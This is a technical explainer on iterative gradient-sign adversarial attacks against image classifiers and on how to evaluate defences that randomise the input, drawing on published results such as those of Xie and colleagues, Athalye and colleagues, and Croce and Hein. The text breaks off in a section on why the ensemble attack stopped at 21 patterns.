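# Iterative gradient-sign attacks and the evaluation of defences that randomise the input

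## Adversarial examples and randomised-input defences

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical pair of images. A standard network correctly labels the original photograph "king penguin", but labels the altered copy "chihuahua", even though the two look identical to the eye.

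Researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples for more than a decade. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which new attacks keep breaking new defences, and concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Randomised-input defences, one family of these proposals, apply a randomly chosen transformation to each image before classifying it, so an attacker who prepares an image in advance cannot know exactly what the network will receive.

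### Loss, input gradient and budget

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks. For an image x, the network computes one raw score per class (the logits), and the softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. We write f(x) for the list of class probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

A loss function L measures how badly f(x) fits the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. If the network assigns the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it assigns 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

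To do that efficiently, the attacker needs the input gradient. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers, three per pixel. For each number, the input gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases and the others stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute the whole gradient. An iterative gradient-sign attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. It moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

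The limit on the total change is the budget, written ε. Here it is usually the most that any one pixel value may move, a limit that mathematicians call an ℓ∞ bound. The running case will be ε = 8/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels. A value of 128 may end anywhere from 120 to 136, and all 268,203 values may move by the full eight levels at once. The attacker's problem is then to choose a change δ that makes

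L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The attack succeeds if the label of x + δ is wrong.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) uses a budget of 8/255 on the small images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 16/255 on larger photographs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses 0.031, which is practically the same as 8/255. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a robustness figure means very little without its budget.

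A per-pixel limit is only a crude measure of whether two images look the same. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is invisible to people but changes many pixel values greatly, so the limit excludes some unnoticeable changes that an attacker could well use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that the limit matches real threats poorly. They defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

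### A classifier with a random first step

A randomised-input defence replaces f(x) with f(t(x)), where t is a transformation sampled afresh from a probability distribution T. Each sample is called a draw. T might include rotations, blurs, added noise or a chain of several of these. The defence of Xie and colleagues is among the simplest examples.

The defence resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to r by r, where r is a random whole number from 299 to 330. It then places the result at a random position inside a 331 by 331 frame and fills the rest of the frame with zeros (black). If r is 310, for example, the frame has 21 spare columns and 21 spare rows. Anywhere from 0 to 21 of the columns can go on the left, and anywhere from 0 to 21 of the rows can go at the top, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 positions. Across all 32 sizes, there are 12,528 possible patterns. The network needs no retraining, and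 its accuracy on unaltered images barely falls.

These patterns need not be equally likely. For example, suppose the program draws the size uniformly and then the position uniformly. Given the sizes above, a given position at size 330 comes up once in 128 draws on average, because only four positions exist at that size, while a given position at size 299 comes up once in 34,848. An attacker who wants to prepare for the likely patterns therefore needs the distribution T, not just a list of the patterns.

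Xie and colleagues expected random resizing and padding to help because an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to the one network on which the attacker computes it, down to the values of neighbouring pixels. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and padding moves them, which may destroy that fine structure. The attacker also cannot correct for a transformation that the program has not yet chosen.

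### From draws to an answer

A randomised defence can give the same image different labels on different runs, so it needs a decision rule that turns one or more random draws into an answer. Three such rules are in common use.

Under the single-draw rule, which Xie and colleagues use, the program transforms the image once and returns the label of the result. Under the averaged-scores rule it makes n draws t₁, …, tₙ, computes the mean

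gₙ(x) = (1/n) · [f(t₁(x)) + … + f(tₙ(x))],

and returns the class with the largest mean probability. Under majority vote it also makes n draws, but records only the winning label from each and returns the most frequent one.

The rules can disagree on the same draws. For example, in a two-class problem, three draws might give the true class probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. The mean is 0.60, so averaging returns the true label. Two of the three draws favour the wrong class, so a majority vote returns the wrong label. Picking one of the three draws at random would give the wrong label two times in three. In experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues, averaging did better than voting, although most earlier work had used voting.

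Taking more draws makes the answer more consistent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. Suppose that each draw of a two-class defence errs independently with probability 0.1. By the binomial formula, a majority vote over eleven draws then errs about 0.03% of the time. If an attacker finds a perturbation that raises the error per draw to 0.6, the same vote errs about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single draw. Voting and averaging suppress rare errors and amplify common ones, so an attack's success depends on whether its perturbation works on most of the defence's random draws.

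### What the attacker may know

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen label (a targeted attack). The budget fixes what the attacker may change. For a randomised defence, the threat model must also specify whether the attacker knows the distribution T and whether they know the actual draw.

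| The attacker has | The attacker can compute | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers to submitted images | No gradients directly; only estimates from many queries or from a substitute network | Black-box |
| The network's weights, but not the transformation | Gradients of the bare network f(x) | Grey-box |
| The weights and the distribution T | Gradients of f(t(x)) for any number of self-made draws | White-box |
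| The weights, T and the draw that the defence will use | The exact gradient of the computation that will produce the answer | Beyond the usual white-box |

Athalye and colleagues complain that authors use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different assumptions, and they prefer to list what is secret and what is not. They make the usual white-box assumption for randomised defences, that the attacker knows everything about the network and the defence except the random values it draws.

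Security engineers generally follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Cryptography still keeps its keys secret, and Carlini and colleagues allow a defence a comparable secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fresh random draw for every image meets both conditions, so the defender may keep it secret. A single random vector, chosen once and added to every output, would fail the second condition because an attacker could recover it by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

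Randomising the input also hides little from an attacker who has the weights and T. Such an attacker can run the whole defence privately, as often as time allows, and measure how often a candidate image fools it before submitting anything. Mucsányi and colleagues remark that random transformations turn a white box partly into a black one. This is true of any single answer, because the attacker does not know which of the possible draws will come up, but that is the only fact the attacker lacks. Athalye and colleagues reject threat models that cap the attacker's computation, on the grounds that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

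### What a robustness figure measures

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The worst-case value, which matters most, is the share of images for which no change within the budget causes an error. Trying every change is infeasible because, with ε = 8/255, each pixel value has up to 17 permitted levels, and the number of combinations for a 299 by 299 colour image has about 330,000 digits.

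An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the perturbed images allowed, typically hundreds or thousands along a path guided by the gradient. If one of them fools the classifier, the classifier is not robust on the original image, but if none does, an adversarial example may still lie off the path. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower the measured value.

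A weaker attack can still lower a defence's measured robust accuracy if it fools images that a stronger attack missed. Suppose, for illustration, that attack A fools 400 of 1,000 images, for a robust accuracy of 60%, and attack B fools only 300, including 100 that A missed. Together they fool 500, and robust accuracy drops to 50%. Both Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend counting this way, image by image across all attacks. Carlini and colleagues also say that when later work cuts a defence's reported accuracy from 99% to 80%, other authors should cite 80%, because the original result was wrong. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and in 2019 the provable figures were far lower than those researchers estimated by attacking.

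When a defence is random, an unlucky draw can look like a successful attack. Suppose a defence averages many draws and labels an image correctly, although any single draw has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. An evaluator who checks one draw after each of 100 attack steps, and stops at the first error, will record a success with a probability above 99% even if the attack has no effect. *Stochastic Security* (2020) warns against this mistake and reports that some images looked adversarial when the evaluators averaged about 10 draws but were consistently classified correctly with about 150. The upper bound holds for a random defence only if the evaluator scores it by its own decision rule, with enough draws that chance is unlikely to change the result.

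### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

The gap between the upper bound and the true value depends mostly on how well the attack fits the defence. In an oblivious attack, the attacker proceeds as if the defence did not exist. Against resizing and padding, that means following the gradient of the bare network and submitting the result. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect resistance to any other. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and is restricted only by the threat model. Against a randomised defence, this usually means attacking the average over many random draws.

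An adaptive attack can still be a weak test of a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences with existing techniques and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested by their inventors with adaptive attacks. A common fault was that the inventors had reused an attack that broke another defence without adapting it to their own.

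An attack on a randomised defence can look adaptive because it includes the transformation in the gradient computation, yet be flawed because it uses only one random draw at a time. Each step is then computed to raise the loss for one particular size and position, but the defence will use another. If the attack fails, there are two possible explanations. Perhaps no change within the budget fools the classifier across most draws, in which case the defence has removed adversarial examples that the bare network had. Or such changes exist, and the attack missed them because each step used the gradient for a different draw. Both produce the same high robust accuracy, so that result alone does not show whether the defence worked.

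## How the iterative gradient-sign attack works

A neural network's loss is too irregular for an attacker to find the change δ that raises it most within the budget. Gradient-sign attacks therefore replace the loss with a linear approximation, for which the best change is easy to write down. The one-step attack uses one approximation, while the iterative attack computes a new one after every small step.

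### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write Gᵢ for the i-th entry of the input gradient at the original image x. For small changes,

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + G₁δ₁ + G₂δ₂ + … + Gₙδₙ.

The budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term without regard to the others. If Gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term adds ε|Gᵢ| to the loss. The best change is therefore

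δ = ε · sign(G),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|G₁| + … + |Gₙ|). A pixel value with a tiny gradient entry moves just as far as one with a large entry, because holding it back would save nothing. This would not be true if the budget limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. Moving one pixel value further would then leave less for the rest, and the best change would be proportional to the gradient.

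The formula also shows how an invisible change can have a large effect. If every gradient entry for the 299 by 299 colour image had size 0.001, changing one pixel value within the budget of 8/255 could raise the loss by only about 0.00003. Changing all 268,203 values could raise it by about 8.4. With random noise of the same size, some changes would raise the loss and others would lower it, and the typical net change would be about 0.016.

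FGSM gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, a simple two-class model that applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the pixel values. Although the loss is curved, it depends on the image only through that sum, so the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, a benchmark of small handwritten-digit images. FGSM with a budget of 0.25, on the scale from 0 to 1, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

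FGSM computes the gradient once, at x, and then moves the full distance the budget allows. In a deep network, the signs of the gradient can change over that distance.

### Many steps: I-FGSM

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced FGSM's single step with a series of smaller ones. They called this the basic iterative method, though most later authors call it iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. The attacker chooses the step size α and the number of steps T.

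1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ, using the true label y.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Add α times these signs to the current image.
5. Clip to the budget: reset any value above xᵢ + ε to xᵢ + ε, and any value below xᵢ − ε to xᵢ − ε.
6. Clip to valid pixels: reset anything above 255 to 255 and anything below 0 to 0 (or use 1 and 0 on the smaller scale).
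7. Return to line 2 until T steps are complete.

The update at each step is xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))), where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the image and "clip" stands for lines 5 and 6.

The fifth line measures distance from the original image, not from the previous step, so the total change stays within the budget however long the attack runs. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the signs instead of adding them.

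Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel value by one level per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the budget, so a budget of 8 gives ten steps. A value can reach the edge of that budget in eight steps, and the two extra steps let it move the wrong way once and still get there.

Some authors, including Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set α = ε/T instead. The steps then cannot add up to more than ε, so the fifth line is unnecessary. The drawback is that a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign.

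Not every attack called I-FGSM has a fixed budget. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested defences such as random cropping, and their equation for I-FGSM clips values to the range from 0 to 1 but not to a budget. Here ε is the step size. They fixed the number of steps at ten and raised ε to make the attack stronger, so with ε = 0.03 a pixel value could move by as much as 0.3. A reader who mistook 0.03 for the budget would think the attack comparable to one with a budget of 8/255, which is about 0.031. Guo and colleagues reported strength as the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the image, averaged over all images. That average cannot be used to work out how far any single pixel value moved, so their results do not convert into robust accuracy at a per-pixel budget.

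### A two-pixel example

A made-up loss with only two pixel values shows both what iteration adds and how it can fail. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, in levels from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, and let

loss = a − b + 0.4ab.

The gradient is (1 + 0.4b, −1 + 0.4a). The loss is 0 at the original image, and its largest value within the budget is 25.6, at both (8, 8) and (−8, −8).

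FGSM computes the gradient at (0, 0), which is (1, −1), and jumps to (8, −8). The straight-line approximation predicts a loss of 16 there, but the true loss is −9.6, lower than at the start, because the product term outweighs the other two. A smaller budget would have produced a higher loss. Along the line of points (a, −a), the loss rises until a = 2.5, then falls, and from a = 5 onwards it is no higher than at the start.

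Starting from (0, 0), I-FGSM steps to (2, −2), where the loss is 2.4, and then to (4, −4), where it is 1.6. Both gradient signs have flipped at (4, −4), so the next step returns to (2, −2), and the attack alternates between these two points however many steps it takes. Smaller steps only bring it closer to (2.5, −2.5), where the gradient is zero and the loss is 2.5.

From the starting point (1, 3) the same algorithm reaches the maximum in five steps.

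| Steps taken | (a, b) | Loss | Gradient | Next point before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | −0.8 | (2.2, −0.6) | (3, 1) |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3.2 | (1.4, 0.2) | (5, 3) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 8.0 | (2.2, 1.0) | (7, 5) |
| 3 | (7, 5) | 16.0 | (3.0, 1.8) | (9, 7) |
| 4 | (8, 7) | 23.4 | (3.8, 2.2) | (10, 9) |
| 5 | (8, 8) | 25.6 | | |

The first step lowers b, and the second raises it again because the sign of its gradient has changed. FGSM cannot make this correction. The starting point also matters here, since (1, 3) leads to a far better result than (0, 0) despite having a lower loss.

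### Random starts and restarts

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the random starting point a regular part of the attack. Their version is called projected gradient descent (PGD), a general optimisation term for taking a gradient step and then moving to the nearest permitted point. When the budget limits each pixel value separately, that point is found by clipping each value to its permitted range. PGD in this literature is therefore I-FGSM with clipping, started from a random point within the budget. An attacker can also run it several times from different points and keep the best result. Each extra run is called a restart.

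In the two-pixel example, a run with step size 2 can get stuck only if a + b is between −2 and 2 at the start. About 23% of uniformly random starts fall in that range, so the chance that three runs from independent starts all get stuck is at most about 1%.

Whether restarts matter for real images, which have many thousands of pixel values, has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The runs for each image ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does, but acknowledged that their runs might have missed isolated, much higher maxima.

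Restarts lowered robust accuracy on the MNIST network trained to resist attack. It was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues changed the direction of the step. Their momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total v of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(vₜ₊₁).

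Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM, while the recommended value, μ = 1, makes all past gradients count equally.

The purpose was to improve transfer, which means fooling a network other than the one used to compute the gradients. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, then tested the resulting images on a related network, Inception v4.

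| Attack computed on Inception v3 | Fools Inception v3 | Fools Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% |

Iterating without averaging made the attack succeed every time on the network it was computed on, but slightly less often on the other network. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue that repeated steps lead into small regions that only one network misclassifies, and that averaging the direction over several steps makes this less likely. An attacker faces a similar problem against a defence that randomises the input, because a perturbation computed on one version of the input must work on another.

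Momentum does not correct for a bad starting point. In the two-pixel example, four steps of MI-FGSM from (0, 0) end at (6, −6), where the loss is −2.4. The accumulated gradient carries the attack past the point at which I-FGSM turned back.

### Automatic step sizes

The attacker still has to choose the step size α, and a poor choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and extremely small steps do not give better results. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) attack adjusts the step size during the run, and the user chooses only the number of steps.

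APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It also adds a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size and the best loss have both stayed the same since then. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first stretch is long so that the attack can explore widely before it settles on one area.

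Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three fixed step sizes, on 43 defended networks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, as the strongest single version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%. APGD did worse mainly on networks whose defences distort the gradient, where the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best.

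### Why iterative attacks became the standard test

An iterative gradient-sign attack takes little compute, since each step needs only one forward and one backward pass. It also always keeps the perturbation within the budget ε. Dong and colleagues point out that attacks which minimise the size of the perturbation while trying to cause an error do not guarantee this, so they do not directly measure a classifier's accuracy at ε = 8/255.

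The main reason, though, is that one-step tests had given badly misleading results. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and one-step adversarial examples, a form of adversarial training. They compared it with a normally trained network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Both networks correctly labelled about 78% of the unaltered images. At a budget of 8/255, the accuracies were as follows.

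| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| I-FGSM, away from the true label | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Training on FGSM examples made networks almost fully resistant to that one-step attack but gave them almost no protection against iterative attacks. Some of these networks were even more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues explain that FGSM uses the true label to make a simple, predictable change, and the network learns to infer the label from that change. They call this effect label leaking, and it disappeared when they used an iterative attack.

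In a more absurd case described by Mądry and colleagues, an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck. FGSM always moves each pixel value up or down by the full budget, so it never produced the grey square.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* showed that training against PGD, unlike training against one-step attacks, makes a network resistant to iterative attacks. The paper's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With an attack budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

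Later tests largely confirmed their measurements. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines two forms of APGD, another gradient-based attack, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of the published MNIST network by about one percentage point, from 89.62% to 88.50%, and that of the CIFAR-10 network by three, from 47.04% to 44.04%. On these two networks, at least, PGD had been nearly as effective as a much more varied set of attacks.

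### What the attack needs

The attack is far less dependable on networks with other defences. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks with non-random defences, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. Croce and Hein note that most papers had relied on PGD or a weaker attack.

The attack needs a suitable loss, and cross-entropy stops working when a network is extremely confident. Suppose that in a two-class problem the true class has a logit (raw score) 2 higher than the other class. The softmax function gives the true class a probability of 0.88, and the gradient is usable. If both logits are multiplied by 100, every predicted label stays the same, but the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, it normally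 works however small the gradient is, but here the gradient is exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and the image does not change.

This happened with a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which labelled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no label, was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss in which any such scaling cancels out, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

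DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

where z_y is the logit of the true class. If the true class has a logit of 9 and the next two have 6 and 4, the loss is −3/5 = −0.6, and it remains −0.6 after multiplication by 100. It becomes positive once the label is wrong. A version aimed at nine different wrong labels in turn brought the accuracy of the same network down to 41.16%.

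Across all 43 networks, replacing cross-entropy with the plain DLR loss lowered the average robust accuracy under APGD from 54.00% to 48.53%, several times the gain from automatic step sizes. Changing the attack's goal can matter even more. In the ImageNet results above, the ordinary network kept 26.4% accuracy when I-FGSM moved away from the true label, but only 1.8% when it took the same number of equally large steps towards the least likely label.

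The attack also needs enough steps of sufficient size. A random start can place a pixel value at one edge of its range when the best value is at the other, 16 levels away for a budget of 8. The seven steps of size 2 that Mądry and colleagues used in training cover only 14 levels, while the twenty steps in their test could cover well over 16. But a large number of steps is little evidence by itself that an attack is strong, because the loss may have stopped rising early. The two-pixel attack from (0, 0), for example, is no stronger after a thousand steps than after one.

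The attack depends most of all on the gradient pointing towards errors that exist. Some defences have gradients that are zero, erratic or misleading even though adversarial examples remain within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and one sign of it is that an attack without gradients does better than an attack with them. On a CIFAR-10 defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, APGD with cross-entropy, which uses gradients, left a robust accuracy of 39.99%, while Square Attack, which does not, left 20.44%. An attacker with full access to the network should not do worse than one who can only query it, so the higher figure reflects a failure of APGD.

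### Forms in current use

Papers from 2025 still use all of these algorithms, but for different purposes. Research on transfer usually starts from I-FGSM and its momentum variants. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) defines I-FGSM with α = ε/T and no clipping, and uses the name PGD only for the clipped version with a random start. The original 2016 I-FGSM included clipping, so only the random start consistently distinguishes PGD from I-FGSM across papers.

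Authors now commonly measure robust accuracy by combining PGD from a random start with AutoAttack. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) do so in *MANI-Pure* for a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. They limit the perturbation to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, run PGD for ten steps, and average the gradient over ten random draws at each step.

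## The first random defences and attacks that ignored their randomness

Two papers from 2017 tested random input transformations on large photographs from ImageNet. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image, while Guo and colleagues averaged over random crops or rebuilt the image in a way that discarded the attacker's changes. Both groups reported high accuracy under iterative attacks. In all their own tests, however, the attacker computed the perturbation on a network with no randomness.

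### Why random transformations looked promising

Researchers already knew that iterative perturbations are fragile. In the paper that introduced I-FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to an Inception v3 network. They measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that the network labels correctly again after a transformation. One test used only images that the network had mislabelled with high confidence before printing. With a budget of eight levels, the destruction rate was 14.6% for FGSM, 64.7% for I-FGSM and 88.9% for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label.

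Digital transformations produced the same ranking. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped as many as 80% to 90% of iterative adversarial images from fooling the classifier in some cases, whereas changes in brightness and contrast stopped fewer than 5% of FGSM and I-FGSM images. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the ranking to the finer structure of iterative perturbations, much as Xie and colleagues later did.

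A fixed transformation loses this advantage once the attacker knows about it. Guo and colleagues gave the example of median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. An attacker can compute gradients through the filter and attack the filtered network directly. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be random and hard to differentiate. The resizing and padding used by Xie and colleagues are easy to differentiate, so their defence relied on randomness alone.

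### Three attackers against resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues tested their defence on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks labelled correctly, so accuracy was 100% without an attack or a defence. Random resizing and padding alone lowered it to 97.3% on Inception v3 and to between 98.3% and 99.3% on the other three networks, one of which had been trained on adversarial images computed against several networks.

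Xie and colleagues tested FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), but not I-FGSM. FGSM used a step of 2, 5 or 10 levels. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and takes the shortest move, in Euclidean distance, that would change the label. C&W uses a numerical optimiser to look for a small change that raises a wrong class's logit above the true one's. DeepFool and C&W had no fixed budget in these tests, so their results are not robust accuracies at ε = 8/255.

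Each attack came in three versions, differing in what the attacker knew and used. The unaware attacker computed the perturbation on the network without the defence. The single-pattern attacker knew about the defence and its range of sizes, but computed the perturbation for one fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame and 16 black pixels on every side.

The ensemble-pattern attacker tried to fool the network under 21 fixed patterns at once. Twenty of them placed the image, resized to 299, 307, 315 or 323 pixels, in one of the four corners or the centre of the frame, and the last resized it to 331 pixels to fill the frame. This attack was so slow that Xie and colleagues ran it on only 500 images. In every case, the defence then classified the attacked image with a fresh random pattern. The accuracies on Inception v3 were as follows.

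| Attack | No defence | Defence, unaware attacker | Defence, one pattern | Defence, 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 5 levels | 31.1% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, 10 levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Using one fixed pattern barely helped the attacker, and C&W did slightly worse than when the attacker was unaware of the defence. Using 21 patterns reduced accuracy under C&W from 97.4% to 62.9%.

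The 21 patterns were a poor sample of the 12,528 that the defence can use. One resized the image to 331 pixels, which the defence never does, and the other 20 all placed the image in a corner or at the centre. If the program draws the size uniformly and then the position uniformly, it uses one of those 20 about once in 350 images. Even this small set cut the accuracy by a third, which suggests that a larger or more varied set would have cut it further, but Xie and colleagues did not try one.

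Athalye and colleagues quote 32.8% as the accuracy left by the strongest of these attacks. This is the defence's lowest figure in the table, but it comes from FGSM, which takes a single step. The undefended network scored 33.0% under FGSM, so the defence gave no measurable protection against that attack.

When a one-step attack beats iterative ones, something is usually wrong with the iterative attacks. This comparison is not quite fair, though, because FGSM changed every pixel value by ten levels, while DeepFool and C&W looked for the smallest change that would fool the network. On the adversarially trained network, C&W was the strongest of the 21-pattern attacks, but accuracy was still 86.1%.

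### Overfitting to a pattern

Xie and colleagues attribute the high figures for DeepFool and C&W to perturbations overfitted to one network and pattern. An invented example with four pixel values shows how badly such a perturbation can carry over. Suppose that the input gradient is

(3, −1, 3, −1) under one random draw, and (−1, 3, −1, 3) under another.

This could happen if the two draws place the image one pixel apart. An attacker who uses only the first gradient changes the pixel values by ε · (+1, −1, +1, −1). If the loss is linear, the change under the draw that the attacker used is

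3ε + ε + 3ε + ε = 8ε,

and the change under the other draw is

−ε − 3ε − ε − 3ε = −8ε.

This move raises the first loss and lowers the second by as much as the budget allows. If the defence uses the other draw, the attack makes the classifier more confident in the true label. Ten steps of ε/10 lead to the same point because the gradient is constant, so taking more steps against one pattern doesn't help.

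Real networks are also sensitive to shifts of one pixel. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues enlarged their 500 test images to 330 by 330 pixels and placed them in a 331 by 331 frame, which allows four positions. The attacker computed each perturbation for three positions at once, and the defence always used the fourth. On Inception v3, accuracy under C&W was 0.8% at the three attacked positions and 70.2% at the fourth. Under DeepFool, it was 0.9% and 97.2%. FGSM with a step of ten levels transferred to the fourth position much better, with accuracies of 34.5% and 38.8%.

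Resizing had an even larger effect. When the attacker worked with images of 330 pixels and the defence enlarged them to 331, accuracy under C&W rose from 2.6% to 97.8%.

The type of transformation matters too. Against a C&W attack computed on the bare network, Inception v3 had an accuracy of only 34.5% with random brightness changes, compared with 96.9% with resizing and padding. Kurakin and colleagues had also found that changing the brightness rarely undoes an adversarial image. A brightness change leaves every pixel in its place, so the fine pattern of the perturbation mostly survives.

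Neither one-pixel experiment involved any randomness, since the defence always used the one pattern that the attacker had left out. The experiments show that a perturbation made for some patterns often fails on another, but they do not rule out a perturbation that works on all of them. In the 21-pattern attack, C&W reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 0.6% on the patterns used to compute the perturbations, so a single perturbation usually fooled the network on nearly all 21.

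### Why the attack stopped at 21 patterns

Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern. They ruled this out as "computationally impossible", because an attack on so many patterns at once would take extremely long and "may not even converge".

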